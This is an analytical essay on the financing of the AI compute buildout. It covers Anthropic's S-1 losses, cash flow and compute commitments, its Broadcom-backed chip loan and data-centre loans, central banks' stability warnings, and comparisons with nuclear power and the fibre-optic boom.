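*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on two expenses. It spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's preferred measure of profit, which also excludes pay in shares, fell from 19% of revenue in the second quarter to 15% in the third. Pay in shares is a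 cost to the company's owners, so the ordinary operating result is the more cautious guide.

Anthropic's *net loss* was $80.7 billion for the first half of the year and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Almost all of it came from a rise in the value of the company's convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $1 billion in this way and its shares then triple in value, the notes are worth about $3 billion, and the company must record a $2 billion loss even though it has paid out no money. Anthropic's notes rose because investors thought much better of the company, and this accounted for $21.9 billion of the third-quarter loss. The rise matters to existing shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company, but it doesn't measure whether AI revenue covers its costs.

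Cash flow is a better test. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, while it spent only $482 million on property and equipment. Anthropic earned 69 cents for every dollar it spent on compute at the end of 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. That figure fell in the third quarter, when operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion. If all of that increase except the donations went on compute, Anthropic spent about $10.5 billion on compute that quarter and earned about $1.60 for each dollar.

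The significance of the slower growth is unclear. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, even though discounts and lower prices on new models reduced the increase by about $600 million, so customers were buying much more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic competed less well for a time against OpenAI and other rivals, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. If he is right, some of the missing revenue went to competitors and still helps to pay for the industry's data centres. But Ramp found that its customers' total spending on tokens had also stopped rising in the same months. Even so, growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year, well above the 2.5 times that the calculation above requires.

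### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic can grow with so little capex because it rents most of its data centres and chips from other companies, which built or bought them because Anthropic had promised to pay. At the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, up from about $50.2 billion six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub. Its fixed purchase commitments had risen from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion. New and amended agreements after June added roughly another $245 billion. These amounts overlap, so adding them together would count some commitments twice.

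The first version of the prospectus left the overall total blank, and journalists calculated their own. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, combined signed deals with an estimate of the capacity Anthropic would need later. Other journalists counted only certain kinds of contract. The amended prospectus gave the total a week later.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
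|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | Tully | The 70% that Anthropic cannot cancel out of $630 billion in seven contracts for computing services and equipment |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Future purchases from cloud companies; leases of chips raise it to as much as $750 billion |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of signed deals, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity from 2028 to 2031 |
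| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A rough total of compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |

Forlini dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases not yet begun came to only about $105 billion then, so most of these deals must be more recent. The estimate for later capacity should be counted separately because those arrangements have no fixed price. It has since grown to $150–175 billion and is not included in the $895.4 billion of commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

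Even the official total includes about $213.8 billion from agreements that Anthropic can end or that will begin only if certain conditions are met, which leaves about $682 billion in firm commitments. The payment dates matter more than the total. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

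If the first amount is part of the second, the payments average about $116 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. With compute at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $127 billion in the first year and $211 billion a year after that. The $211 billion is about three times its present annual rate. Anthropic would reach that level in less than a year if it kept growing at its third-quarter pace, and in under three years if growth fell to 50% a year. It would also have to pay for any capacity it ordered in the meantime.

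If sales stopped growing, the first year's commitments alone would slightly exceed revenue. Anthropic could survive that for a while, because it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed selling shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion two days later, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It would have raised only about $74 billion at the top of the proposed price range, even if the underwriters had taken every optional share, so investors evidently wanted more than the company had planned to sell them.

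Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic itself has. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. About four-fifths of its revenue comes from fees that depend on use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. It has started to offer lower prices to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years, which would reduce the gap but also the revenue from each token.

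Some of Anthropic's commitments will also outlast the equipment. Its leases of chips through the chip designer Broadcom run for five years, but certain agreements for power and buildings run for 20, and Anthropic bears the cost if fuel gets more expensive. In 2040 it may be paying for a gas plant that it agreed to in 2026, whatever chips it is using by then. These agreements are a longer-lasting risk than unwanted chips, the usual worry about AI hardware, because Anthropic can replace the chips within a few years but has to keep finding a use for the power.

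### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, up from about $6 billion at the end of 2024. In February 2026 it told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, when it expected revenue of more than $280 billion. In July it put its planned compute spending at $856 billion, 43% more.

These numbers are similar in size to Anthropic's, but Anthropic's total adds up contracts, most of which would be hard to escape, while OpenAI's figures are plans, which it can change and has changed. In late 2025 Altman spoke of commitments worth about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. The February figure of $600 billion looked like a cut, though part of the difference was the shorter period. Spread evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030, it comes to $120 billion a year. If the July figure covers the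 same five years, it comes to $171 billion a year, close to the annual rate implied by Altman's earlier figure.

Suppliers also have commitments. Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of them, some stretching past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Adding this to the AI developers' totals would again count some data centres twice, because Alphabet is buying equipment partly to serve Anthropic, which has promised Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion.

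### Demand that comes from two companies

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and one of the AI boom's harshest critics, argues in his newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, that demand for AI computing comes from far fewer customers than it appears to. He says OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of it, both spend more than they earn, and much of their money comes from the companies that sell them computing. If investors stopped funding the two, the cloud companies would lose the customers they are building for.

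The contracts give him a good deal of support. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion of contracted future business. According to Kahn, Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Its pledge to Google alone roughly equals a year of Google Cloud's revenue at the latest rate. Forlini notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and also buy its products.

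Current revenue is weaker evidence for his view. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose by about $15.6 billion over the year to September 2026. Anthropic probably spent around $10.5 billion on compute in that quarter, divided among several suppliers. Even if half of that had gone to Google, it would explain only a third of the increase. OpenAI also rents from Google, so the two together may explain more, but a large part of the growth probably came from other customers. The cloud companies' current revenue therefore comes from a broader range of customers than their order books do.

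Anthropic's customers seem to have paid for its computing in the first half of 2026, since its operations brought in more cash than they used. This seriously weakens Zitron's argument that investors' money keeps the whole system going, at least for Anthropic. Its customer base is also getting wider. At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from 950 a year earlier. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had been. Zitron's argument may still apply to OpenAI, which spent billions of dollars more than it earned in 2025.

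The industry's main reply is that it cannot build fast enough. Anthropic says in its prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute". It has an incentive to say so because it wants to sell shares, but it also paid a high price for $5.0 billion of short-term capacity, which is stronger evidence. Equipment makers report the same shortage. Dell had $95 billion of unfilled orders for AI servers at the end of July, nearly six times its sales of them in the previous quarter.

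A shortage of compute can make demand from customers look higher than it is, because AI developers also want compute for research. If Anthropic earned enough from customers to cover its bills and then rented more chips to train a new model, those chips would add to the shortage as much as chips rented to serve customers. Investors fund such research at first, but later sales have to pay for it. Buyers who expect shortages can also order more than they need, as data center developers did with grid connections in Ohio.

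### How long chips last

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued that cloud companies overstate their profits by spreading the cost of their servers over five or six years. He said Nvidia releases better chips so quickly that the old ones are worth little after two or three years. He estimated that the companies would understate their depreciation, and so overstate their profits, by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

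Annual depreciation depends heavily on how long companies assume their servers will last. TrendForce expects AI server sales of about $479 billion in 2026. Spreading that evenly over six years gives about $80 billion of depreciation a year, compared with $160 billion over three years. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly, while Meta raised its own figure to five and a half years.

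Burry's objection does not affect the comparison of capex and operating cash flow, because depreciation does not change how much cash a company has spent. But depreciation does affect how much revenue the investment needs. If the IT equipment had to pay for itself in three years, the yearly cost of a trillion dollars of data centres would rise from $224 billion to about $340 billion.

Cloud companies respond that their old chips are still in heavy use. Michael Intrator of CoreWeave said in November 2025 that the company's A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, were fully booked. He also said that when the contract for a group of its H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them to a new customer at 95% of the original price. A Google executive said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were running at full capacity. Both companies have an interest in saying this, though Intrator's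 statement is specific enough that it would embarrass him if it were false.

A simple model suggests that both sides could be right. Suppose the full cost of a calculation falls by 29% a year, in line with the 40% yearly gain in chip efficiency. In a competitive market, the owner of an old chip can charge no more than the same work would cost on a new one. If electricity is 7% of the cost at the start, the old chip is worth running until its rent has fallen to that level:

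0.71ⁿ = 0.07, so *n* ≈ 8 years

An eight-year-old chip can still be in constant use, as Google's are, but its owner earns less from it every year. The capital recovery factor is calculated as if income stayed the same. If net income instead falls by 29% each year for eight years and investors want a 9% return, the chip must earn 39% of its price in the first year, compared with 24% under the constant charge. Owners of a trillion dollars of data centres would then need about $307 billion in the first year instead of $205 billion. Burry is right that a chip loses most of its value early, even if people keep using it for longer than he expects.

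Rents have not fallen that steadily. CoreWeave could charge 95% of the original price because chips were scarce, which especially helps owners of old equipment. If the new data centres end the shortage, the same contracts may renew at much lower prices.

A shortage of power would instead push owners to retire chips earlier. With efficiency improving 40% a year, new chips do more than five times as much work per watt as those released five years earlier. An owner with no spare power to run both loses money by keeping the old chips, because the same electricity would earn far more in new ones. Amazon has been storing new servers for lack of power, so it may have a good reason to retire chips that still work.

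## Loan contracts and financial-stability reports: who loses if demand falls short

How fast a chip loses value matters most to those who lent the money to buy it. A loan contract shows who has agreed to bear the losses, in what order and for what return. The interest rate gives some idea of how likely lenders think a default is, but the contract can't show the actual likelihood.

Anthropic's financing is unusually well documented. In November 2025 the company said it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing that plan, with $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for buildings. Lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026.

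### The chip loan

The chips are Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which Broadcom helps to design. They belong to AI XPV Platform, a *special purpose vehicle* (a company that exists for one transaction). It borrows from investors, buys more than 1 GW of TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. The lenders are led by funds that Apollo manages, with Blackstone and several global banks. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment they could claim after a default.

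The debt comes in three classes, or *tranches*:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

If Treasury yields are about 4.5%, the average interest rate is about 6.1%. At that rate, five equal yearly payments of about $8.2 billion would repay the whole loan. Each payment would equal nearly all of Anthropic's yearly revenue when it announced the plan, but only 12% of its yearly revenue at the rate it reached in the third quarter of 2026.

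If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds of a sale go first to the holders of A1 and A2, the senior lenders. Broadcom then covers what they are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The holders of B, the junior lenders, get only what the racks fetch above the senior debt. The following table shows the losses if Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding, ignoring interest and legal costs:

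| Sale price of the racks | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Nothing | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

Junior lenders lose first, but Broadcom can lose much more, even though it lent none of the money. Senior lenders lose only if the racks sell for less than $1 billion or Broadcom fails to pay, so they are mostly taking a risk on Broadcom.

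Each rent payment reduces the debt, but the racks also lose value. If they lose 29% a year, the rate at which better chips make computing cheaper, they would be worth about $17 billion after two years, against $22 billion of remaining debt. On these assumptions the racks would not be worth more than the debt until about the end of the fourth year, so for most of the lease the lenders would depend on Anthropic's income or Broadcom's promise.

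### What the interest-rate gap measures

The unsupported tranche pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on what Broadcom's backstop is worth to the lenders, because A2 is also first in line for repayment.

The gap gives only a rough idea of how likely lenders think a default is. If they expected to lose half their money in a default, an extra 2.75 points would compensate them for a 5.5% chance of default each year. Some of the gap probably pays them for uncertainty, or for holding debt that is hard to sell, so they may think default is less likely than that.

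It also doesn't show whether Anthropic could have borrowed the whole sum alone. Investors who accepted 8.5% on $4.5 billion of unsupported debt might have wanted a much higher rate on $34.5 billion, or refused to lend it. Junior lenders may also benefit from the backstop, since Broadcom could take over the lease and keep paying the rent. Without that possibility, they might have asked for more than 8.5%. Epoch AI's upper limit therefore applies only to the tranches of this loan as it stands, and the backstop may have been worth more than that to Anthropic.

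### The building loans

Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. Each will rent its building to Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, which will supply the space to Anthropic.

| Site | Developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 billion |
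| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 billion |

At Epoch AI's average construction cost of $12 billion per gigawatt, the five sites would cost about $17 billion, and the loans would cover almost nine-tenths of that. The loans for the last two sites are larger than their construction cost would be at that average. Either these sites cost more than average to build, or the loans also cover other costs, such as interest before any rent comes in.

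Google supports the rent, on terms that vary by site. At Lake Mariner, it can pay what Fluidstack owes and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, it received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. Its support for each building begins only when that building's lease begins. Until then, the lenders rely on TeraWulf's promise to finish construction.

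The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the Broadcom-backed A2 tranche. Epoch AI suggests that lenders want compensation for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support. The value of that support is even harder to estimate here because the debt has no comparable tranche without it.

Fluidstack's initial lease at Lake Mariner runs for ten years, while Anthropic's lease of the chips runs for five. The rent due after the chip lease ends therefore depends on someone wanting to fill the building with new chips.

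### How far this kind of lending can grow

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The evidence supports this for the next year or two. Investors lent $4.5 billion backed only by Anthropic's payments and used racks, and they lent for the buildings before construction began. Large deals continued in November, when SpaceX arranged $32 billion of debt to pay for access to chips (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*).

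But the unsupported tranche is only 13% of the chip loan. Suppliers that profit from the project back the rest of the loan and the rent on the buildings. The financing is therefore better evidence of lenders' confidence in Broadcom and Google than of confidence in Anthropic.

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip loan as the first in a platform for more than 20 GW of equipment through 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, 20 GW would need up to $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom supported the same share of that debt, its maximum exposure would be about $580 billion. For comparison, FactSet (2026) put the total debt of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at around $700 billion in July. Repayments on the early loans would keep Broadcom's exposure below the maximum, and lenders may ask for less support once AI developers have a longer record of paying. But a guarantee is worth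 less as its provider makes more of them, so suppliers could reach the limit of what they can credibly guarantee before investors run out of money to lend.

The sums needed are also much larger than anything Anthropic has raised. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that projects $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. The $50 billion in Epoch AI's case study is about 0.5% of that.

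Weaker borrowers already find it harder to raise money. In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, citing heavy capital spending, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Oracle has signed leases of 15 to 19 years for data centres, many of them to serve OpenAI, that total almost three times its planned capital spending for the fiscal year. According to Faisal, CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 were trading in November at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of around 18%. That is more than twice the rate on Anthropic's junior debt, though Anthropic's lenders have a claim on the racks. An AI company without a strong sponsor may well run short of finance while Anthropic can still get it.

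### Circular financing and ordinary supplier credit

In *circular financing*, a supplier's money or guarantee helps a customer buy the supplier's own products. Broadcom's backstop is a current example. It made most of Anthropic's chip loan cheaper, and Broadcom makes money when Anthropic uses more of the chips.

Makers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells, have a similar practice. They often guarantee the chips' future value so that customers can borrow against them, according to a United States Federal Reserve finding reported in Chinese by Fan Zhijing (樊志菁) for the business news outlet Yicai. Suppose a lender advances $100 million on a set of chips and the maker promises that they will be worth at least $40 million in three years. If they then sell for $25 million, the maker owes the lender $15 million. Chip designers and hyperscalers often buy shares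 in the same customers, so they could lose on both the guarantee and the shares, and their balance sheets may show much less than they stand to lose.

Supplier credit is an old and legitimate practice. A tractor maker may let a farmer pay over five years from the harvest, and the sale is good evidence that farmers want tractors. Suppose instead that a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the maker's chips. The maker reports $10 billion of sales, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for any AI. In effect, the maker has exchanged chips for shares. Investors who take those sales as evidence of independent demand will overestimate that demand and may then fund another round.

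Supplier credit overstates demand when the customer cannot repay from its own sales, or would have bought far less without the supplier's help. Anthropic's chip loan looks fairly ordinary by the first test, since its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic would have bought far fewer chips without Broadcom's help. Borrowing without that help would add $660 million of interest, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its latest rate, so it could probably afford the chips now without Broadcom. When Anthropic announced the plan, the same interest would have been more than 7% of its revenue, and lenders might not have provided the money at all. A similar loan to OpenAI would be a more misleading sign of demand, because OpenAI relied on investors to cover its losses in 2025.

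One company can also have several roles in a project. Google has invested in Anthropic, sells it cloud computing, supplies the design of its chips and supports the rent on the buildings that will hold the chips. Each role makes business sense on its own, but together they mean trouble at Anthropic would hurt Google in several ways at once.

### The central banks' warnings

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank acknowledges that AI investment has supported global growth, but worries that the rapid spread of this financing is tying more parts of the financial system together, making trouble in one more likely to reach the others. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank expected about half of AI infrastructure spending to need outside finance, mostly debt.

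The Federal Reserve published its own review that month, with its first section on borrowing for data centres. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) and Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, report the main figures:

| Measure | Amount | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds that hyperscalers will issue in 2026 | Over $305 billion | Bank of England |
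| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, to October | Over $680 billion | Federal Reserve |
| Outstanding public debt for advanced computing | Over $1.1 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Commitments of seven large companies outside their recorded debt | Over $3 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Hyperscalers' debt and commitments together | Over $4 trillion | Bank of England |

The Bank puts hyperscalers' bonds at about 8% of this year's issuance by companies with investment-grade ratings, while the Federal Reserve puts advanced computing at 31%. The Federal Reserve's figure includes more kinds of AI borrower and measures them against a smaller total that excludes banks and other financial companies.

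The $3 trillion committed by the seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) includes more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started. The rest, over $2 trillion, consists of guarantees of equipment's future value and *take-or-pay* contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. These commitments have grown faster than the companies' recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

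These totals measure obligations, not expected losses. They include payments due many years from now at full value, although $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today at 5% interest. Companies will also receive something for most of the money, such as the use of a data centre. Some obligations cover the same asset, as when Fluidstack owes rent and Google guarantees it. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) also distinguishes the Bank's measure of obligations from losses that have already happened.

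According to Lichtenberg, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold much of the riskier data-centre debt. But the largest American banks still have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities. Much of that would be safe even if AI revenue disappointed, since utilities, for example, have other customers. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that it is "hard to know where risk resides", which can make investors sell more quickly when their mood changes.

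The Bank is also concerned about investors who hold no AI loans. Suppose a hedge fund has $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money. If its investments fall by 2% to $98 million, it has $8 million of its own money left. To bring its investments back to ten times its own money, it must sell $18 million of them. It may sell government bonds because they are easy to sell, even if AI shares caused the loss. If many funds do this at once, bond prices fall and governments pay more to borrow. Many governments already have high debts, which would limit how much they could help.

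That has not happened so far. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, according to Morningstar, before their shares partly recovered. Some hedge funds made recent price swings worse by cutting their borrowing, but the Bank found that the effects on other markets were limited. It sees a more severe fall as the greater danger.

AI borrowing may also cause harm without any defaults. The Bank thinks the demand for capital may be raising interest rates around the world, which would make households and governments pay more to borrow.

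### One scenario of weak demand

Suppose cheaper rivals hold Anthropic's revenue at $70 billion a year, about its present rate. Its existing commitments would cost about $70 billion in the year to September 2027 and an average of about $116 billion a year after that. At its present cost structure, other expenses would add about $31 billion a year. Anthropic would therefore be short by about $31 billion in the first year and $77 billion in each later year. Its cash, available credit and the money from its share sale come to about $228 billion. After the first year, $197 billion would remain, enough to cover the shortfall for about two and a half more years, until around spring 2030.

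Anthropic would probably act long before then. It could cancel flexible contracts, train fewer models and ask suppliers for easier terms. Its shareholders would lose heavily as the share price fell. The chip lenders would benefit from the time before any default, because every rent payment reduces what they are owed. But suppose banks withdraw their credit and Anthropic stops paying in late 2029, two years after the last racks arrive.

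*The landlords* would lose their income next. Without Anthropic's payments, Fluidstack might be unable to pay rent at the five sites. If all the loans charged 7.75% interest and the rent repaid them over ten years, the payments would be about $2.2 billion a year. Google could easily cover that from its operating cash flow of around $42 billion a quarter, provided its support at each site is as strong as at Lake Mariner. Google would then have these data centres to fill when it might already have too many.

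*The chip lenders* would be owed about $22 billion on the earlier assumptions. If the vehicle had repaid all the tranches at the same rate, $19 billion of that would be senior debt. The racks might sell for $17 billion in a normal market, but suppose they sell for half that, about $9 billion, because many companies are cutting back. The senior lenders would take all of it, and Broadcom would pay them the other $10 billion. The junior lenders would lose the $3 billion they were still owed.

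The suppliers would suffer most. Broadcom would have to pay the $10 billion it guaranteed just as orders for new chips were falling. Lenders call this *wrong-way risk*, where the event that triggers a guarantee also weakens the company that gave it. Google would have the same problem on a smaller scale. It would owe extra rent, its stake in Anthropic would be worth less, and it would lose one of its largest cloud customers.

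If there were only one such loan, the damage would probably stop there. But if such loans financed 20 GW of data centres, lenders might start to doubt the guarantees before anyone had claimed on them. They would then charge more for new loans or refuse to lend, even to data-centre builders whose tenants were still paying. Those builders would order fewer chips, which would further reduce the suppliers' income.

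The racks would still work, so a buyer who paid $9 billion for equipment that had cost more than $30 billion could rent it out cheaply and make a profit. Users of AI might then pay less because lenders and suppliers had lost money.

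## Past investment booms: railways, nuclear power and fibre networks

British railway passengers in the 1850s and internet users in the 2000s benefited from networks whose first investors had lost heavily. Nuclear reactors worked, but their electricity never became very cheap. Three cases are too few to estimate the odds for AI, but each tests one step in the argument. Nuclear power tests whether cheap energy makes a cheap product, fibre tests whether a growth rate is a safe guide to investment, and railways test whether a useful technology repays its investors.

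### Nuclear power: cheap fuel and expensive reactors

Altman's phrase "too cheap to meter" comes from a 1954 speech to science writers by Lewis Strauss, chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission. Strauss expected the next generation to have electricity that cheap at home, travel quickly and safely, live much longer and see no great famines. He said he was speaking for himself, not the Commission. Nuclear advocates later argued that he must have meant fusion, which the Commission was studying in secret. NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the American nuclear regulator's history of the phrase, finds no evidence for this in his papers. When radio reporters asked him a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, he repeated the prediction and compared such power to water, which he called too cheap to be metered. Altman also used the comparison with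 water in March 2026, but said that people would buy intelligence on a meter.

Electricity companies disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel was such a small part of a customer's bill. Even with free fuel, customers would still have had to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff.

The cost of nuclear power depends heavily on the return the reactor's owner requires. Suppose a 1 GW reactor costs $6 billion to build and produces 8 TWh a year for 40 years. At a 7% return the capital recovery factor is 0.075, so the owner needs $450 million a year, or $56 per megawatt-hour, before buying any fuel. At 10% that rises to $77. The Congressional Budget Office says the required return matters so much in its own cost model because the owner pays most of the cost up front and earns it back over a long life. If the reactor costs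 three times as much to build, the owner needs $169 per megawatt-hour even at 7%.

American reactors begun after 1970 cost on average more than three times their estimates, not counting interest. The utility regulators' research institute, NRRI (1980), expected the Shoreham reactor on Long Island to cost at least five times its first estimate. Its owner finished it but never ran it commercially. Over about a decade, the time needed to plan, license and build a reactor grew from six or seven years to ten or eleven, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (1979). Delay also adds interest. At a rate of 7%, spreading the same spending over ten years instead of six adds about 15% to the total.

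Building more plants did not bring costs down either. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Kavlak and colleagues found from five decades of American data that later plants cost more than the first of their kind. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Altman's plan for a factory that produces a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week depends on repetition lowering costs.

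A data centre has a similar cost structure to a reactor, and electricity makes up only about 7% of its yearly cost in Epoch AI's model. The nuclear case is therefore strong evidence that cheap power won't bring the cost of AI down to the cost of its electricity. It is much weaker evidence against cheap AI in general, because chips and software keep improving, whereas a megawatt-hour from a new reactor is no more useful than one from an old reactor.

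### Fibre networks: a false growth rate

Internet technology became much cheaper in the 1990s, and the public wanted it. Investors still lost a great deal of money, partly because they believed a false figure for traffic growth. In 1998 the United States Commerce Department reported that internet traffic "doubles every 100 days", which would multiply traffic by about 12.5 each year.

Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traced the claim to UUNet, a network company owned by WorldCom. A 1997 paper from the software company Inktomi quoted UUNet's chief scientist, and analysts, journalists and officials then repeated the figure. WorldCom was the only source for the figure in the government's reports. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom denied any intention to mislead and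 said the figure had described the capacity of its own network.

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months had been nearly true for a short time. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* reports that American backbone traffic rose from about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 two years later, almost tenfold a year. Web browsers and flat-rate access had just brought in the general public. After that, traffic roughly doubled each year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who was among the first to question the claim, showed that anyone could have checked it. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown about 17 million-fold. In *Internet growth*, he calculated that each of 500 million users would then have needed 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most had modems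 that carried at most 28,000 bits a second, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

Investors also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network, though the internet used only a tenth of it. Odlyzko's shares and growth rates for the end of 1997 are enough to project demand four years ahead:

| Kind of traffic | Share of bandwidth in 1997 | Growth per year | Size in 2001, if the 1997 total is 1 |
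|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 0.66 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 1.73 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 1.60 |
| Total | 100% | | 3.99 |

Odlyzko estimates that demand grew about fourfold. Over the same four years, companies increased the miles of fibre fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew 500-fold. If the internet's share had grown 12.5 times a year, as claimed, total demand would have risen about 2,500-fold. Anyone who believed the claim would have thought the industry was building too little.

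Telecom companies laid about $90 billion of fibre between 1997 and 2001, according to the Dallas Fed, and by April 2001 they were using less than 3% of the long-distance backbone. Carriers objected that only "lit" fibre, with equipment attached, should count as supply, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Their objection was reasonable, since it makes sense to lay spare strands while a trench is open. But the price of bandwidth fell by an average of 65% in each of two successive years, which is hard to explain without a real surplus. Many homes still had slow connections because companies had neglected the last stretch of wire to the customer. Amazon's servers, stored in warehouses until they can get electricity, are a similar mismatch between parts of a network.

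*Supplier loans* made the losses worse. Lucent, the largest American maker of telecom equipment, lent customers money to buy its products. CFO magazine put these commitments at $7.2 billion in March 2000, about 19% of a year's sales, while InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel* put them at $8.1 billion. Lucent's rival Nortel gave $150 million in credit to NETtel, which then went bankrupt. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reported a highest bid of $21.4 million for NETtel's assets, or 14 cents for each dollar of Nortel's credit. Broadcom's backstop for Anthropic's chips exposes it to the same risk of a customer failing while orders fall.

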